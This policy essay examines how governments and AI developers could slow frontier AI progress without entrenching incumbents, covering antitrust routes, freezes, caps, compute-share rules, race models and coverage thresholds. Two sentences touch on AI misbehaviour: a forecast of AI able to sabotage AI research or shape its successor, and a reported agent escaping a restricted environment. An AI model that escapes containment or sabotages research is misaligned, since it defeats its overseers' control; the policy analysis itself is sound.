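Companies have options besides a new antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of testing and sharing information about incidents, but the main routes leave less room for a pause.

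| Route | What companies get | Protection from private lawsuits | Use for an agreed pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a described plan | None | Only if the department is willing to approve it |
| Advisory opinion from the FTC | The agency's view of a proposed plan | None | Only if the FTC is willing to approve it |
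| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, with actual instead of treble damages | Partial | None, because the act excludes limits on output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Yes, for the sharing | None |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for companies that follow an agreement the government has approved | Yes | Possible, if officials find it necessary for national defence |

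Felstead has argued since *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust law may deter even beneficial cooperation. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he suggests amending the cooperative research act to cover output limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a public, temporary and reviewable process. He also wants the two agencies to restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more open to guidance than his September remarks imply. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.

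Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the strongest existing tool. Most of the act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in emergencies, lapses unless Congress renews it, but the act's termination clause exempts section 708 from expiring.

To use it, the president or a delegated official must first find conditions that may directly threaten national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include critical infrastructure. Officials then consult companies and draw up a voluntary agreement. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, companies keep records for the antitrust agencies to inspect, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews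 it. A company that acts within the agreement has a defence against antitrust suits, but loses it if its real aim was to evade the antitrust laws.

The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic, so that more would reach hospitals. An AI pause would instead hold a product back, and officials would have to argue that this helps national defence. The present administration seems unlikely to try, because it wants American developers to outpace China.

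The attorney general's finding is the most valuable safeguard for newcomers. It gives the government a reason to reject terms that go beyond safety, such as a rule that keeps later developers out of the meetings. It is much less useful if officials hear only from the largest companies.

### What changes when a legislature acts

A statute removes most of the antitrust problem, because competitors who obey the same law have not conspired. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords challenged a rent control law as price fixing. The Supreme Court held that the city had imposed the limit by itself and that the landlords' obedience did not turn it into an agreement.

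A law gives companies weaker protection from antitrust claims when it lets them set the limit themselves. California once required wine producers to file their prices and wholesalers to stick to them. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this system from antitrust law because the state enforced the prices without reviewing them. A state slowdown law would face the same objection if it enforced whatever pace the leading developers chose. Congress can write an explicit exemption into a federal law, but companies that choose the pace can still choose one that suits them.

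Companies may also lobby together for a slowdown law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not bar railroads from jointly campaigning for laws that hurt the trucking industry, even if that was their purpose. It later extended this immunity to lobbying executive officials. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a slowdown, even if they all hope it will put start-ups out of business. The immunity covers only the lobbying, so it would not protect a side agreement to slow down while Congress deliberates.

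Antitrust law does very little to stop regulatory capture. If companies ask for a self-serving statute and get it, the courts will generally leave it in place, as they did when cigarette importers challenged New York's escrow laws. Any protection for newcomers therefore has to be in the statute itself.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

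Safety advocates complained that the leaked bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. They have a good case on blocking models. The danger that Amodei describes builds up over several generations of models, and it would be hard to prove that any one of them was about to cause a catastrophe. The leaked bill would therefore work better for stopping a model in an emergency than for slowing development.

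The same feature makes it fairly favorable to entrants. A new developer could release its model without waiting for permission, and if the government objected, it would have to go to court. Overriding state laws could help small companies too, because following one set of rules costs less than following several. But it could also remove stricter state rules without replacing them with anything comparable, as Teachout fears. The outcome depends on which state laws the final wording overrides.

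### Deciding model by model

The United States already has a form of case-by-case control. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials may see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Commerce Department export controls made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

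Case-by-case control has advantages for safety. Officials can act within days, respond to what a particular model does, and ignore thousands of harmless ones. Nobody has to guess years ahead which threshold will matter. A small developer with an unremarkable model never has to deal with the government.

The danger for competition is that an order can apply to just one company. Anthropic's two best models were off the market for 19 days while its rivals went on selling theirs. If its nearest competitor had been three months behind, as in the earlier example, 19 days would have been about a fifth of its lead. Because this order applied to a leader, it if anything helped the companies behind it. Officials could use the same power against a start-up, and it would do more harm there because a start-up may have no other model to sell.

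The June order does not prove favouritism, since officials may have had good grounds for it, but outsiders have little means of checking. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority in this area, also exempts the department's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from much of the usual court review. A company that suspects unfair treatment has few ways to contest it and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next model. Large companies have staff in Washington and are better placed to maintain those relationships.

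Informal requests also bring back the antitrust problem. If officials ask each developer separately to delay a release, and each decides for itself, there is no agreement between competitors. If the developers then agree on dates among themselves, the government's approval may not protect them. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The White House accord commits six companies to regular meetings on standards, but it gives them no clearer protection than the oil companies had.

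Congress could keep the speed of case-by-case control but remove much of officials' discretion. It could require officials to publish the criteria for holding a model back and give the company written reasons, and it could allow a quick appeal to a judge. It could also let the company release the model if officials have not objected by a set deadline. The deadline would matter most to a start-up, which can raise money to cover a wait of 30 days but not one of unknown length.

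## Choosing what to limit

A slowdown can limit how fast developers advance, how capable their models become, how they use their computing power or how much danger they create. Each kind of limit holds back different companies, even when the same rule applies to everyone.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published four options for the United States in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would begin with the simplest and move on to rules that work better but take longer to prepare:

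- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research;
- a limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as 1% a month, which outside assessors estimate for each company.

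They recommend using either the compute shares or the limit on research models, but not both.

### Freezes, speed limits and caps

A freeze stops every developer at its current level. A uniform speed limit slows them all by the same proportion. A capability cap stops only the developers that have reached a certain level, so it restricts the leader first. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November amount to a cap that rises in stages.

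Suppose the leader is 6 units of capability ahead of a follower, both advance by 1 unit a month, and the rule lasts 12 months.

| Rule | Time until the follower reaches the leader's starting level | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 12 months if the leader also gains half a unit a month in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 months | 6 units | Does not apply |
| Freeze | 18 months | 6 units | 12 units |
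| Half speed for everyone | 12 months | 6 units | 12 units |
| Cap at the leader's starting level | 6 months | 0 units | 6 units |

The freeze and the half-speed limit both leave the gap at 6 units. But at half speed the follower needs 12 months to cover those 6 units, so its lag doubles. A customer comparing two models on sale today cares about the gap in units. The lag in months determines how long the leader can charge for an ability nobody else offers. A rule can therefore look neutral on one measure and favour the leader on the other.

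Of these rules, only the cap closes the gap. The leader stops at once while the follower continues at full speed, and after 6 months customers have two suppliers of equally capable models.

The example assumes that both companies would advance equally fast without a rule, which favors the follower. Supporters of a slowdown expect AI to speed up AI research, and the company with the best models would probably speed up most. If the leader advanced 2 units a month and the follower 1, the gap would grow from 6 units to 18 in a year, and a freeze that held it at 6 would help the follower a great deal.

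A freeze on training runs might not cover smaller experiments, or inspectors might miss them. If the leader secretly gains half a unit a month this way, the freeze ends with a gap of 12 units instead of 6. Under the cap, the same secret research leaves the two companies apparently level from the sixth month, which benefits customers while the cap lasts. When the cap ends, the leader can release a model 6 units better and regain its old lead. A cap also gives the leader a particular reason to cheat, since its researchers have no permitted way to improve its models while the follower's are still catching up. A cap works only if someone can measure capability, for instance with an index that combines many tests.

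A speed limit is harder to specify than a cap because nobody can set the speed of research directly. Regulators would probably have to limit compute instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The model excludes by assumption a burst of progress from better software alone, though preventing such a burst is one purpose of a slowdown.

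Some supporters want a limit above today's speed, which would bind only companies that accelerate. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A limit of 1.5 units a month would slow a leader moving at 2 but not the follower in the example.

A company can also freeze on its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. For a follower that keeps going, this works like a cap at the leader's level, and only the leader makes a sacrifice. Irving admits that the condition is awkward, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals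 were pausing too.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, a company could still do research with its older models, so it would lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

The resulting delay is modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delay if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland stresses that these are the middle values of very wide ranges, and would prefer a longer wait.

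The calendar length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Lifland expects the wait to delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the company keeps it up. Anthropic also put off training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime.

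Amodei does not specify what a new model's capabilities must exceed for the wait to apply. If the comparison is with the best existing model, only the leading company has to wait, and followers can catch up without waiting. If it is with the developer's own previous model, every developer has to wait.

In the example, suppose that each new generation of models takes 6 months and adds 6 units, and that a two-month wait stops research completely, which exaggerates its effect. A company that has to wait then takes 8 months per generation and averages 0.75 units a month. If only the leader waits, the follower catches up after two years. If both wait, the follower stays 6 units behind, but its lag grows from 6 months to 8.

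The AI Futures Project's nine-month version would do more for followers. A leader can now use its newest model for research before anyone outside has access to it. Under the nine-month rule, the best model it could use would usually be one it had already been selling for months. A follower able to buy that model would have as good a research assistant as the leader. Lifland and colleagues favour the rule for a different reason, because it delays when an AI becomes able to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to its own aims.

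### Minimum shares of compute

If a company must use 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, at most 5% remains for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the safety compute, so that auditors don't have to argue about which projects count as safety work. A company would then gain little from disguising capability research as safety research, since its rivals could read it. Newcomers would also get the leaders' safety research for free.

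If every company can use the same percentage of its chips for capability research, the ratio between them stays the same. At 5%, a leader with a million chips could use 50,000 and an entrant with 100,000 could use 5,000, so the leader would still have ten times as many. The requirement to reserve at least 70% of chips for customers is much harder on the entrant. A start-up working on its first model has no customers, so it would have to rent out that 70% or leave it idle. Although the rule applies the same percentages to every company, it favors established ones unless it exempts companies that have nothing to sell yet.

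Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid this problem by capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute and letting each company choose how to use the rest. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In an illustration with a slightly looser limit, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. If every incumbent did this at once, the extra capacity would probably push prices down, which would benefit customers but make it harder for an entrant to fund its research by selling a slightly worse model.

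A limit in absolute numbers mainly restricts the largest companies. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total compute for research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. If the cap were 50,000 chips, the leader and the entrant in the example could each use up to that number. Regulators could also let companies trade their allowances.

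These rules need not apply all the time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company would face incentives to move resources towards safety or spreading AI's benefits only once it passed the threshold. Until then, the rule would have no effect on competition.

### A maximum level of risk

A limit on risk binds whichever company is most dangerous, which may be the leader or a careless follower. Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal rule if officials can carry it out well, because a company could be allowed to go faster if it became safer. It might, for example, adopt a training method that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. A start-up with a safer method could then overtake an incumbent, much as Tesla profited from emission standards that other carmakers struggled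 to meet.

The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the risk, so the assessors would rely on judgement. Lifland and colleagues concede that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse this. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute for the time being. A large company would probably also be better at persuading assessors, since it can afford a department to write its case.

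If a regulator limits each company's risk separately, the total risk still grows with the number of companies. A company limited to a 1% risk each month could create a risk of about 11% over a year. Three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 30% over the year, if their accidents were independent, and ten companies about 70%. A regulator could limit the industry's total risk instead, but then every newcomer would reduce the risk the others may take, and incumbents would have a strong reason to keep newcomers out.

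### When rivals restrain themselves

How strict a limit has to be depends partly on what companies would do without one. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe given current safety research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the leading model passes the threshold, both firms share a risk of disaster, which never falls and may rise as the model moves further past it.

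In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, the leader at some point waits for the follower. When the firms are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together at speed g.

The follower races because it adds no danger while it is behind, and every step raises its profits. If it moved slowly, the leader would also have to wait longer and might decide not to wait. The leader waits because a disaster would cost it everything, and because it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. The result is like the cap in the earlier example, except that the leader gives up its lead voluntarily.

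Whether this works depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard. In the profit formula given earlier, α applies to a firm's own progress and β to its rival's. Pacing is possible if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. Racing is possible if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. This second limit is higher because, when its rival will race anyway, a firm weighs the danger only against the gain from its own speed.

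In one of their numerical cases, the hazard is 0.9, which falls between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Two firms level at the threshold would each earn 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that slowed down against a rival determined to race would earn 1.5% less than if it raced too. In a case like this, a law might only need to assure each firm that the other will hold back.

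However, the leader does not always wait. If the best model is already far beyond the safety threshold, waiting takes too long and the leader never stops racing. Voluntary restraint is therefore least likely when the industry has already delayed it for a long time.

Hidden research also makes pacing less likely. Suppose both firms are supposed to go at half speed, but one secretly goes at full speed for 6 months before its rival can notice. It gains 3 units, as measured in the earlier example. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot take back those 3 units. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing breaks down if detection takes longer than a certain time. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the risk.

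### How much faster companies race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to race. The model covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to customers. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

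Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For a racing company, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting profits later. The prize's share of the industry's value is π, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the total is about 8.3%, nearly all of it from the contest for the prize.

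If one rule binds all three companies, none of them falls behind by slowing down, and each month of delay reduces the danger from all three. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
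| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Compute in the model doubles every six months, so even a research share of 0.06% is not a freeze. After 69 months, that share is more than three times the compute a racing company used for research at the start. This assumes that investors keep paying for chips at the same rate throughout a slowdown of nearly six years, which seems doubtful.

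Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than doing both. When Gan raises the safety share to 25%, the three companies put the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% when a common rule limits research as well. The companies' response is exaggerated because they care only about the prize and what they are worth at the end, and earn nothing from serving customers before then. Still, it is a good reason to pair a minimum for safety with a minimum for serving customers, as the AI Futures Project does.

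In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that taking extra compute for safety research from customers, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. Taking compute from customers suits established companies better than newcomers, because established companies have customers to take it from.

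If only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the common rule brings. This result doesn't settle the case for Irving's conditional pause, because companies in Gan's model choose a fixed research share and so cannot threaten to resume.

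Gan is cautious about competition policy. A common rule moves compute from research to customers, but the model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show that customers are better off. Gan would treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Felstead pointed out that a promise to develop products later is itself a limit on output, so courts may not accept that distinction. The common rule in the model also maximises the companies' joint profits, as a cartel tries to do, but most of the gain here comes from surviving, and the public shares in that.

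### Which results depend on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose staff chose them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model's results of 69 months and 6% depend on these assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

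The benefit also depends on safety research making progress. Gan set the productivity of this research to match another AI Futures Project judgement, that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would be to go at full speed. People who doubt that safety research can make good use of the time should reject the model's case for a slowdown, however worried they are about AI.

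Gan's 12-month delay and Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year both involve cutting capability research to a small share of compute. The two figures agree, but they are not independent, because Larsen and Dean's estimate comes from the AI Futures Project itself.

Both economic models also leave out the companies central to the entrenchment debate. Fudenberg and Koh include a leader and a follower but no new entrants, and Gan's companies all start from equal positions. The models are therefore much more informative about how much danger a rule prevents than about which companies it keeps out.

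### More competitors at the frontier

Letting followers catch up helps competition, but it puts more companies at the most dangerous level. In the earlier example, a cap at the leader's level closed the gap, leaving two companies at the frontier instead of one.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the second company adds no danger, but in Gan's model each company adds its own. Part of that danger comes from having a capable model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A follower still has to take the training risk, even if the leader took it months earlier.

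Companies also race harder when there are more of them. With two companies, each would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 5%. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three companies and 10.6% with four, because each has more rivals to beat and bears a smaller part of the harm it risks. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. Companies race because private research can put them ahead. Gan finds that they would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately.

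A binding rule removes the pressure to race, so extra companies add danger only through the additional models they build. If each company adds a fixed amount of risk, going from three companies to five at an unchanged pace raises the total risk under Gan's strict common rule from 6% to about 10%. Under the milder rule, with at most 12 months' delay, it rises from 47% to about 65%. The calculation assumes a follower's model is no safer than the leader's, which is probably too pessimistic if followers can learn from the leader's mistakes. Even so, the added risk from extra competitors looks tolerable under a strict limit but large under a weak one.

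The level of the cap also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, any number of firms could be at or below the safety threshold without danger. A government that sets a cap early can therefore let followers catch up at little risk, but one that acts late would bring more companies up to a level that is already dangerous. A government in that position may do better to slow everyone equally, accept that followers stay behind for longer, and protect customers in other ways, such as limiting what the leader can charge.

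## Deciding which models and developers are covered

After choosing a limit, a government has to decide which developers the limit covers. Leaving out a developer whose models are as dangerous as the leader's weakens the slowdown and gives that developer an unearned advantage. But if the limit covers a developer whose models are harmless, it may remove a future competitor without making anyone safer.

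Lawmakers have five main ways to decide which models and developers a slowdown covers. They can list companies by name, or they can set a threshold for a company's revenue or spending, or for a model's training compute, measured capability, or distance from the best existing model.

### Thresholds in current law

The best-known laws on frontier models all start by using training compute to decide which models they cover. They mostly require testing, reporting and published safety plans, and none imposes a slowdown, but a slowdown law could easily borrow their definitions.

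| Law | Training compute | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Some duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in annual revenue |

The EU AI Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is concerned with. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of business users, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

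SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to replace the spending test with California's revenue test.

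Compute is an especially practical measure because a developer knows before it starts training whether it will exceed the threshold. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws with compute thresholds are largely based on the assumption that capability comes from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have increasingly turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which a limit on training compute does not count.

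### How the definitions classify four developers

This example uses four invented developers. The incumbent has the best model and many customers. The newcomer has billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue, like Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions before it had a product. The copier is a small firm that distilled its model from the incumbent's for about $8 million. The laggard is a large technology company that spent heavily on a disappointing model. The capability scores use a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

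| | Incumbent | Newcomer | Copier | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $5 million | $30 million | $50 billion |
| Annual spending on AI research | $15 billion | $3 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Training compute of best model (FLOP) | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Capability score | 165 | 160 | 158 | 140 |

If danger depends on capability, a good definition covers the first three developers and leaves out the laggard. Revenue and spending have separate rows below because they lead to different results for the newcomer.

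| Definition | Incumbent | Newcomer | Copier | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a list written last year | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability score of at least 155 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Within 10 points of the best model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

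Officials can quickly write a list of covered companies, and the White House accord in effect has one, since it applies to the six companies that signed it. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and the companies already on it have an incentive to lobby for adding their rivals.

A revenue test can miss newcomers, and this is the gap most likely to undermine a slowdown. If a law froze only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a newcomer below that threshold could overtake the incumbents within months. That would be good for competition, but the law would not cover the company with the most capable model.

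No test based on money or compute covers the copier. New York's original clause on distillation would not have helped much, because it would have counted the copier's model as a frontier model, but the copier had not spent the $100 million required for the law to apply to it. The European Commission could designate the copier's model if the Commission noticed it.

Including the laggard in a reporting law is only a nuisance. A freeze would do more harm, because the laggard has the money to become a serious competitor but would be stuck at 140. The EU's approach of letting a developer argue for an exemption would help here.

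Both capability tests classify all four developers correctly today, but they give different results as models improve. Suppose that a year later the incumbent has reached 180 while the copier has stayed at 158. The fixed threshold still covers the copier, but the relative one no longer does, even though the copier's model is as dangerous as before. A relative threshold therefore makes sense if the aim is to stop companies racing at the frontier, and a fixed one if the aim is to control a particular dangerous ability.

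A relative threshold also depends on information that the leader controls. If the incumbent had an unreleased model at 175, disclosing it would raise the line to 165 and free both the newcomer and the copier, so the incumbent could keep them bound by not disclosing the model.

The law's purpose determines whether it is worse to include the laggard or to miss the copier. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice when deciding which uses of compute count as capability research. They prefer to include too much, and want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid it. That preference is sensible for safety but harms competition, since the developers wrongly included are often those trying to catch up.

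### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies rather than individual models, because much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally before release, and how far it lets them automate research. A threshold for models misses some of this and goes out of date when developers change their methods. They would instead base coverage on a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, and set the threshold high enough to exempt start-ups.

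Covering companies rather than individual models suits a slowdown well, because a rule that limits capability research to 15% of a company's compute can't be applied to a single model. Spending is a better measure than revenue for deciding which companies to cover, because a spending threshold covers a newcomer as soon as the company starts to build at scale.

The obvious gap in coverage is a developer that copies others' work. An incumbent could also pay an outside laboratory to do research that the incumbent is not allowed to do itself. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, which addresses research moved to a subsidiary but not research contracted to an independent firm.

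A law could cover any company that either spends above a threshold or has a model above a capability threshold. In the example, this would cover the copier. The laggard would still be covered unless it could apply for an exemption by showing that its models are weak.

### How a capability index works

Amodei has moved towards capability thresholds too. In September he suggested either limiting the compute used for capability research or blocking models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers the second option, run by a qualified agency, because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down.

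An agency would then need a way to measure capability. A single benchmark is a poor choice, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the test stops distinguishing between them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

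1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the values together from the available results. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, not every model has to take every test, so researchers can add harder benchmarks as old ones wear out.

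The score is imprecise. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has lately risen by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so this range represents more than five months of progress. A threshold of 155 would fall inside it, and a company could dispute whether its model was above or below the threshold. The units are also somewhat arbitrary, so ten points near the top of the scale need not add as much danger as ten points lower down.

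The exact score matters less in the AI Futures Project's plan. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch index to adjust the required shares of compute over time. An error of a few points would then make the limits slightly too loose or too tight, whereas under a strict threshold it could determine whether a company may train at all.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a better predictor of text, and that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

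A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To calculate log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, a developer takes a text the model has not seen, notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%, and perfect prediction would score 0.

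Pachocki expects models to have new and unpredictable abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

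Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the limit. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

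Developers calculate the measure anyway, and it does not lose its usefulness over time as benchmarks do. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can also forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An inspector could therefore act before the finished model exists.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks pretraining loss is a weak basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

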